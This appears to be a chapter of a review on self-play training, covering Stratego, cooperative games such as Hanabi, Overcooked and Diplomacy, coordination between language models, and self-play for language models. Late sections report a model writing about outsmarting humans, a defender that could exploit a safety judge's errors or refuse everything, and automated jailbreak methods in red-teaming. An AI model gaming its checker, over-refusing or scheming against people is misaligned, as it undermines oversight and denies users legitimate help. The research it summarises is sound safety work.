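Sokota and colleagues report no measurement of Ataraxos's exploitability, which nobody can calculate exactly in a game as large as Stratego. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) calculated exact exploitability for five smaller games. Across more than 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play or on growing populations of strategies did no better than ordinary policy-gradient training. This supports Ataraxos's general approach but doesn't show how exploitable Ataraxos itself is.

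Sokota and colleagues also report no test against an adversary trained to beat a frozen copy of Ataraxos, although the code is public. Ataraxos might be weak in long stretches of manoeuvring, because its training games ended in a draw after 100 moves without a battle, while Strategus allows 200. Its belief network learned from Ataraxos's own games, so its guesses could also be wrong about an opponent who arranges or moves pieces very differently. The developers tried to reduce this risk by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, a common way to improve a network's performance on unfamiliar data.

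Niemeijer, a great player, could not find a reliable weakness in 20 games over three weeks. The program might still have a weakness that takes thousands of games to discover, like the ones adversaries found in KataGo. The demonstration at the world championship added 40 games against a wider range of styles, but the opponents there had even less time to study the program.

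## Hanabi, Overcooked and Diplomacy, where agents must work with strangers

In a cooperative game, a misunderstanding hurts both players, whereas Ataraxos gains when an opponent misreads its pieces. Agents that learned by self-play often misunderstand players they did not train with. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in three games: Hanabi, in which partners exchange hints about cards; Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen; and Diplomacy, in which seven rivals need temporary allies.

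### Why partners are harder than opponents

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, but in a cooperative game it isn't safe with every partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) show why with two examples in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive one, the agent makes the choice that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it makes the choice that could earn both players 8 points, but they get 1, the worst possible result, if the human makes a mistake.

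Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake, usually because the players follow different conventions. A convention is a choice, such as driving on the left, that works because everyone makes it, although another choice would have worked equally well. The two agents in the corridor failed this way because one had learned to keep left and the other right. Players in a cooperative game can fail completely if they follow different equilibria, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game they would both still get the value of the game.

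### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 point if they match and 0 otherwise. An agent trained by self-play settles on one lever and always scores 1 with its copies. Another training run may settle on any of the ten, so agents from separate runs score 0.1 on average.

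A cross-play matrix shows such failures. Each row and column represents an agent from a separate training run, and each cell gives the average score when the two play together. Suppose four runs settle on levers 3, 7, 3 and 9.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (lever 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 2 (lever 7) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 (lever 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 4 (lever 9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

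The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 1. The other twelve cells hold the cross-play scores, which average 0.17 here and would approach 0.1 with many runs. The matrix also shows that runs 1 and 3 share a convention, which can't be inferred from the average alone.

If one of the ten levers pays only 0.9, agents trained by self-play avoid it, because copies of the same agent can earn 1 from any of the others. Agents from separate training runs then match one time in nine and average 0.11. But the 0.9 lever is the only one that a stranger could single out, so two players who both choose it for that reason score 0.9 every time.

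Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, finds this solution by changing the training partner. The agent still plays with a copy of itself, but in each game the program randomly relabels whatever the rules treat as interchangeable, here the nine levers that pay 1. If the agent picks the 0.9 lever with probability q, so does its copy, and their expected score is

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

The first term covers games in which both agents pick the 0.9 lever. The second covers games in which both pick one of the other nine, where the relabelling gives them a one-in-nine chance of matching. The score is 0.11 when q is 0 and 0.9 when q is 1. In the experiment, agents trained with Other-Play chose the 0.9 lever and scored as well with strangers as with copies of themselves.

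### Hanabi and arbitrary signals

In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to build five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Three wrongly played cards end the game.

A hint can also carry a hidden message. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. Such a code saves hints, but a stranger will think the hint is about blue cards. Hu and colleagues found two agents from the same training method, one of which used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" while the other took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

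The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, and there are 120 ways to rearrange them, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes. Other-Play gives each player its own random rearrangement in every training game. When one player hints "blue", the other may see a hint about red cards, so a code that depends on a particular colour fails and the agents don't learn it.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using three random starting points for each of four network designs. They paired all the agents trained by the same method and ran 10,000 games per pair. The base method was SAD, the best self-play method for Hanabi at the time. In some versions, agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard.

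| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. A high self-play score is therefore almost no help in predicting how well an agent will play with a stranger. The prediction task improved cross-play slightly more than Other-Play did, although nobody designed it for that purpose. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task led agents to act on the literal meaning of hints about the cards.

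Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The human-agent pairs averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on 3 and equally well on 2.

These averages count the points earned before a third wrong card ended the game, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Many researchers score such games as 0. Under that rule, the self-play agent could have averaged at most 3.75 points, since only 3 of its 20 games ended without a third wrong card, and the Other-Play agent could have averaged at most 13.75.

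The self-play agent in this test had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point. Its poor results with people show the main limit of a cross-play matrix, which is that agents may share conventions nobody else uses if they all come from the same method. Hu and colleagues treat a high cross-play score as necessary for working with people, but their result shows that it isn't sufficient.

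### Conventions that symmetry does not remove

Other-Play removes codes that depend on which colour a player names, but not codes that treat all colours alike. One agent trained with it used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This code works even if the colours are relabelled, but a stranger wouldn't understand it.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) isolates the problem in a game with two levers and two rounds. Once the players have picked the same lever in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Relabelling the levers affects neither rule, so both are optimal under Other-Play. But an agent that repeats will always fail in the second round with a partner that switches, so the players need some further way to choose between the rules.

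The programmer must also specify for Other-Play which parts of the game are interchangeable, and finding these symmetries can be computationally hard. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for them by training agents at successive levels, each of which learns to respond to the one below it. Hu's team had tried this idea without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time.

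*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead presents a method that learns the transformations from the game, including some that go beyond relabelling. In Hanabi, agents trained with 11 of these averaged 23.59 points with transformed copies of themselves. They therefore gave up little of the maximum score to become more flexible, although a transformed copy is a less demanding partner than a person.

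### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test how well agents work with people. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20 points. The game has five kitchens that test different kinds of coordination, including a cramped one where the cooks easily bump into each other and one where neither cook can make a soup alone.

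Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to train a network to imitate human play, and the other half to train a second imitation network to stand in for a human partner in tests. They then trained an agent to score as many points as possible with the first network as its partner, and compared it with agents trained by self-play or in a population of agents that learned together.

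The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the human stand-in. The agent trained with the imitation network did better with the stand-in. Imperfect human play lowers the best score any partner could reach, but this explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored much higher than the self-play agents.

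Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with human data did better than the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned the agents' habits during the game and worked around them, which the stand-in could not do.

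In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited there while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually kept going round in one direction, repeatedly colliding with the human until the human gave way. The agent trained with human data used both pots and sometimes followed the human's route.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The imitation network played more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may have helped by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not the network resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because the population agents had failed too. But agents that learn together in a population can come to play alike, so those partners may not have varied much.

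### A pool of varied partners

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested whether varied partners could replace human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start, and save each one at the beginning of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
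2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to score as well as possible with all of them.

Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and versions saved at different points in a run differ in skill. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them. AlphaStar's league also stored earlier versions, but used them as opponents to prevent cycling.

Strouse and colleagues measured how many soups each pair delivered when the agent played with partners it had not met in training.

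| Test partner | All saved versions | Final versions only | Final versions, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Skilled self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Including earlier versions of the partners in the training pool more than doubled deliveries with the human imitation. Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks helped only when the pool lacked those earlier versions. An agent that has practised only with experts apparently doesn't learn what to do when its partner is slow or makes mistakes.

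In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Pairs with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than pairs with any other type, including agents trained with a model that imitated human play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. One participant noticed that some partners seemed to know they had to move around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

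This supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, that variety matters more than resemblance to people. But the imitation partner in the comparison was trained on very little human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll's team, and used half of them to train it. The study shows that varied artificial partners can be better than a model built from so little data, but not that they are better than one built from good human data.

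A pool of training partners can also leave out preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, in which a human wanted to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions, and the mixed soups were worthless. All of its skilled training partners had learned to maximise the game's reward, and none of them favoured tomatoes.

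Other researchers have tried to create variety deliberately instead of relying on random starts. The CoMeDi method trains agents to score well with themselves but badly with the agents already in the pool, so that each new agent finds a different convention. Agents could meet this goal by sabotaging any unfamiliar partner, so the method also trains them from positions reached in mixed play. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, in which only the CoMeDi agent beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human. The evidence for that lead is modest (p = 0.045) and comes from one kitchen.

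### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy combines cooperation with competition. Seven players move armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the supporting order matches the attack. In the no-press version, players can't send messages, so allies have to infer each other's plans from their moves.

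In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. Each turn, DORA looks one turn ahead and approximates an equilibrium over a small set of promising orders for each player. There can be more than 10^20 legal combinations of orders, so DORA finds new candidates by taking combinations that already look good and changing the orders of neighbouring units.

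DORA was first tested in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, a zero-sum game with no need for allies. Top human players could practise against it as much as they wanted beforehand, but DORA still averaged 87% over 26 games against them, or 78% after a correction for luck. But an adversary trained against a fixed copy of DORA won 90.5% of its games, so DORA, much like KataGo, was far from an equilibrium despite playing better than people.

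In Diplomacy, which has seven players, Bakhtin and colleagues tested one agent against six copies of another. A drawn game divides the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each player holds. An agent as good as the other six would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| One agent | Six copies of | Average score of the one agent |
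|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

The games between the two DORA runs are the clearest evidence of clashing conventions, because each run did badly among six copies of the other. If one run had simply learned to play better, it should have scored more than 14.3% in those games. Two allies might agree on whom to attack but not on which of them attacks and which supports, and then neither order works. Six copies of the same network don't have this problem, so they cooperate while the outsider falls behind.

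The agent that started from human play used the same search and learning methods as DORA, but took its candidate orders from a network trained on human games. It did far better than DORA among human-like opponents, but just as badly among copies of DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play can reach very different equilibria depending on where it starts, and that only some of them suit human players.

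### Staying close to human play

Starting from human games isn't enough if later self-play changes the conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that agents trained this way became worse at predicting human moves as training continued. Their new agent, Diplodocus, therefore uses a penalty for departing from human play throughout training. In place of the plain expected score u, each player maximises

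u − λ × KL(π, τ),

where π is the player's policy, τ is a fixed network that imitates people, and KL is a measure of how far π departs from τ. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. As in DeepNash's training, the best compromise is to choose each order a with a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is its average score, but here the reference policy is human play.

Suppose people choose order A 80% of the time and order B 20%, and B scores 0.02 more on average. With λ = 0.1, the player chooses B 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01 it chooses B 65% of the time, and with λ = 0.0001 it almost always does.

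When Diplodocus plans a turn, it assumes that the other players' values of λ range from 0.0001 to 0.1, so some play much like the imitation network while others choose better moves more reliably. It usually plays with λ = 0.0001 itself. In effect, it looks for the highest-scoring response to players who follow human conventions but blunder less than the imitation network. This should work better than a best response to the imitation network alone, which can come to rely on mistakes that people seldom make.

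Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different ranges of λ, in a 200-game tournament. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The 62 people who took part ranged from beginners to experts.

| Agent | Average score against a mix of programs | Average score against people (50 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
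| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| Best response to imitation | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 players with at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. Three experts judged the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with.

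The scores against people have standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but its 4-point lead over the best response to imitation could easily be. The difference between Diplodocus and the best response to imitation is clearer in the games among programs, where the standard errors are 1 point. The continuing penalty also helped in those games. An agent that started from human play and then trained by ordinary self-play, without the penalty, scored 15%, barely better than DORA.

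### Human data or varied partners?

Strouse and colleagues did better without human data in Overcooked, while Bakhtin and colleagues did much better with it in Diplomacy. The number of possible conventions may explain the difference. Suppose people use one of K conventions, and each self-play run finds one of the K at random. A pool of 32 runs misses the human convention 3% of the time if K is 10, but 97% of the time if K is 1,000. There are few sensible ways to share the work in a small kitchen, but very many ways to form an alliance in Diplomacy. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool.

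The length of the game also matters. A partner who walks clockwise round a kitchen reveals a convention within seconds, and an agent trained with many partners can learn to follow it. In the lever game, the players must choose before they can observe each other. A varied pool of training partners wouldn't help, because every partner trained by self-play avoids the 0.9 lever, and an agent trained with them would too.

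Human data shows directly which conventions people use, but collecting it is expensive, and an imitation network can be wrong in situations the recordings don't cover. In Carroll's experiments, a planning program did well when it had an exact model of its partner but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly wrong. Unlike people, an imitation network also doesn't adapt to its partner during a game.

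These are reasons to combine the two. A varied pool prepares the agent for unfamiliar behaviour, and human data helps it learn which behaviour is likely. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) combines them in Overcooked by training a model of partners on simulated agents, then adjusting it with a small amount of human data.

### Language models as partners

Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they might share human conventions. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* by giving models from different companies the rules in words but no practice games.

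In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, but the rules don't specify which animal the light stands for. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and take 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5. Removing the wall guarantees a net gain of 5 points. If Bob guesses from the light and reads it correctly with probability p, they average 20p − 10 points, so signalling is better only if p is above 75%.

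Most pairs of models scored well below the guaranteed 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean the cat, but GPT-5.2 took it to mean the dog, which it called the "natural convention". Gemini 3 Pro was consistent enough to succeed when paired with itself, so a self-play test would not have revealed the problem.

Stronger models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always switched on the light, whatever the animal. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned more, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases rather than 75%, and switched on the light for both animals instead.

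Words can help models coordinate by making one choice stand out, but they can also make a second choice stand out. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs for a lever game in which one lever was worth slightly more, at 1.01 points, and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-scoring lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. In another game, the programs almost always succeeded because they independently matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order. Agents that see only unlabelled options couldn't have used that convention.

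Hayler and colleagues also gave both players a short written rule telling them to avoid any signal that an equivalent signal could replace. With this rule, the models consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points. The rule reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less when the models wrote programs instead of choosing each move.

Like Other-Play, the rule requires developers to agree on a general principle in advance, though not on how to play any particular game. It can also make agents too cautious. In games that gave players time to establish a convention during play, the models kept choosing the safe option.

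## Language models trained by playing against themselves

The language models that misread each other's light signals had never been trained together. Researchers also train language models by self-play, hoping to make them better at reasoning or harder to misuse.

A language model is a policy network that gives each possible next token a probability. A move is a whole message, often with a long stretch of reasoning before the action itself. The probability of a message is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the update used for AlphaGo's self-play network also works for language models.

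Self-play with language models differs from self-play in Go in two ways. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so self-play may only bring out a skill it already had. Also, outside games, no rules determine who won. Training can take the result from the rules of a game, from running a program or from another neural network's judgement, which is the least reliable of the three.

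### Why AlphaGo's search is hard to transfer

In his 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Jang explained why AlphaGo Zero's method of learning from visit shares has been difficult to use with language models. A Go board has only 361 points, but a language model almost never writes the same sentence twice. If 1,600 simulations begin with 1,600 different sentences, each sentence gets one visit, so the visit shares are equal and don't show which sentence is best.

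The search could branch at every token instead, but there are about 100,000 possible tokens. Jang suspected that AlphaGo's selection rule would be too greedy and would lead the search to obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem. A half-finished argument is also harder to score than an unfinished game of Go. Jang didn't rule out a return of search, though. He thought it might suit mathematics better than business negotiation, because in mathematics one can back up and try another path.

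Without search, the model gets one result for an entire answer. Patel illustrated how little information such feedback can provide with an untrained model that must find one correct token among 100,000. Showing it the right token supplies log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information. If the model guesses and is told only whether it was right, a guess supplies about 0.0002 bits on average, because almost every guess is wrong. Training from results works much better once a model can solve some of its tasks.

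### Simple games as practice for reasoning

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three zero-sum games and then tested them on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a bluffing game with three cards) and a bargaining game called Simple Negotiation. The current model played both sides, and a prompt specified its role. It wrote out its reasoning before each move and received a reward of 1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game. Training took 400 steps on eight GPUs.

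The table gives average scores on eight tests, in percent. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
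| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two had already received more training and gained 2 points or less. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B's average to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point.

Liu and colleagues think the games teach the model patterns of reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to label the patterns in the model's games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions were labeled as using case-by-case analysis, while 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions were labeled as using expected-value calculations. These figures fit the explanation but don't establish it, since case analysis is common in mathematics anyway.

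Some of the gain may come simply from learning to give a properly formed answer. Before training, Qwen3-4B won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. In Pig Dice, which was not part of the training, Qwen3-4B won 0.2% of its games before training and about 98% after training on any one of the three games. A jump that large, whichever game the model had practised, suggests that the original model often failed to produce a valid move. The same fault would lower its scores on reasoning tests.

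Training one network for two opposed roles was unstable at first. Liu and colleagues kept a separate running average of results for each role in each game, and subtracted this baseline from each result before using it to scale the update. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 60% of games, draws 20% and loses 20%, with a win scored as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The first player's average result is then +0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. A single baseline for both roles would be 0, so subtracting it would change nothing. Subtracting separate baselines reduces the average squared result from 0.8 to 0.64.

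Without these baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its text shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the baselines, the score rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues call the failure "thinking collapse" and attribute it to noisy updates.

### A task setter and a solver

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model write programming tasks and then solve them. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. Every task involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out the missing part. If the program squares a number, the three kinds of task look like this:

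1. Given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
2. Given the program and the output 9, find an input that produces it. Both 3 and −3 are correct, so the checker runs the program on the answer instead of comparing it with the original input.
3. Given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, write the program. The checker tests it on pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

Before accepting a task, the system runs the program to check that it works and rejects programs that use certain risky packages. It also runs each program twice and discards it if the outputs differ. These checks show that a task has a definite answer, but they don't test whether solving it is useful for learning.

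The setter's reward is meant to encourage useful tasks. The solver attempts each task several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the setter gets 0. Otherwise the setter gets 1 − r, where r is the solver's success rate. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the setter gets 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times.

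However, the setter can't arrange for exactly one success. If the solver has a chance q of succeeding at each of eight attempts, the setter's average reward is

1 − q − (1 − q)⁸.

The last term is the probability that all eight attempts fail, in which case the setter gets 0 instead of 1. The rule therefore favours tasks that are hard for the solver but that it can sometimes solve. The average reward peaks at 0.65 when q is about 26%. At q = 5% it is only 0.29, because the solver usually fails all eight attempts.

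Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics problems. The table shows the mean of the coding and mathematics averages, in percent.

| Starting model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

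The larger coding models gained more. The 7B coding model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on programming tasks it generated itself. Its overall score was 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people scored 48.6.

That best model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, had started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B instead of the coding version. From the same start, Absolute Zero scored 46.8, 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero, and SimpleRL-Zoo, which used 8,500 human-collected mathematics problems, scored 46.3. From Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero scored 19.2 and SimpleRL-Zoo scored 20.5. Training on self-set tasks therefore worked about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on human-collected problems, with the advantage that nobody has to collect the problems.

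A setter can also produce repetitive tasks. To prevent this, the system shows it a few earlier tasks and asks for a different one. When Zhao and colleagues removed these examples, the 7B model's average fell from 46.8 to 43.8. Restricting the model to the first kind of task lowered it to 43.3.

Zhao and colleagues also reported that the Llama model produced some worrying text, which they call an "uh-oh moment". While reasoning about a task, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several such passages and concluded that such a system still needs human oversight. A few passages can't show that self-play was the cause. Showing that would require comparing how often the same model writes such things before and after training.

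### An attacker and a defender

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used self-play to make language models safer. In their system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request from a set of 26,000, half harmful and half harmless. The defender replies, and a separate network, WildGuard, judges the exchange.

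The defender earns reward for safe replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns reward when the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request. Without the rewards tied to harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. Each role can reason before it writes, and the other role never sees this reasoning.

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the judge would rate every reply as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores 0. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below 0. The attacker can't lower that score by switching to another request, so no request brings it below 0. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't reach an exact equilibrium. Also, "safe" here means only that the judge rates a reply as safe.

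For their main control, they trained only the defender, against a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Columns two to four give the percentage of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful reply, so lower is better. In the last two columns, higher is better.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | Conversation score |
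|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4 | 51.4 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks, plus conversation practice | 12.2 | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, plus conversation practice | 8.0 | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play made the defender harder to fool than training on fixed attacks did, but the defender also refused a few more harmless requests. Both methods made the model worse at ordinary conversation. Also training the model on its own earlier replies fixed this but undid part of the safety gain. Without this extra training, self-play took 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks. With it, the two methods took almost the same time on a Llama model, so extra computing time probably doesn't explain the difference.

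The drawbacks varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B became much safer, but its conversation score fell from 24.7 to 21.4. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, a Llama model trained by self-play answered about 53% of harmless requests, compared with 94% when it could reason first.

A fixed test set can overstate safety, so Liu and colleagues also used three attack methods that adjust to the defender's replies. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans its attack over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66% against the 14B model and from 88% to 80% against the 7B model. The success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a single request, fell by about half against the 14B model, from 21.8% to 10.8%. None of the three methods trains a new network against the frozen defender, as the tests that repeatedly found weaknesses in KataGo did, so a dedicated adversary might succeed more often.

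Self-play also helped the attacker by making its tactics more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Once an attacker finds a tactic that reliably works, training doesn't push it to find another until the defender learns to resist the first.

Errors by the judge are harder to rule out. If WildGuard fails to flag some kind of harmful reply, the defender can learn to give such replies and still be rewarded. Liu and colleagues retrained the 7B model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and it did better than the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 measures. Other networks judged the adaptive attacks. The gains therefore don't depend on one judge's errors, though the judges could still miss some of the same harmful replies.

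*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable automatic checkers, notes that a model can exploit a checker's error only if it can produce the answer that triggers it. A checker that seems dependable with a weak model may therefore fail with a stronger one.

### Does the opponent have to learn?

SPIRAL compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents: a random player, Mistral Small 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Training collapsed against the random player. Against the other two, the model improved at first, then levelled off below the self-play model. SPIRAL concluded that the model had found tricks that worked on one opponent and had stopped learning to reason.

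The win rates against Gemini partly support this. After 16 steps the model had won none of its games, which gave it almost no information to learn from, so the comparison partly reflects a slow start. By step 384 it was winning 62.5%, so Gemini hadn't become too easy. Something else limited the model's improvement, and a plausible cause is that it learned tricks that suit only one opponent. Training against a varied group of fixed opponents would show whether self-play is necessary.

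The self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. The team takes this as a sign that self-play kept the games steadily challenging. The rise in test scores is better evidence of learning, because a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games.

In *Absolute Zero*, training the setter to write better tasks made little difference. Zhao and colleagues ran a version in which the current model still wrote the tasks but received no reward for writing good ones. It averaged 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method and 39.8 before training, so about four fifths of the gain came from practising on checked tasks. The setter in this version still changed as the solver learned, because both were the same network.

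Self-RedTeam's control, a defender trained on fixed attacks, had neither an opponent that learned nor a supply of new attacks, so this comparison also leaves open which of the two produced the gain. Training a defender against fresh rewrites from an untrained attacker would separate them. Given the *Absolute Zero* result, new attacks alone might account for much of the gain.

### Gains from random rewards

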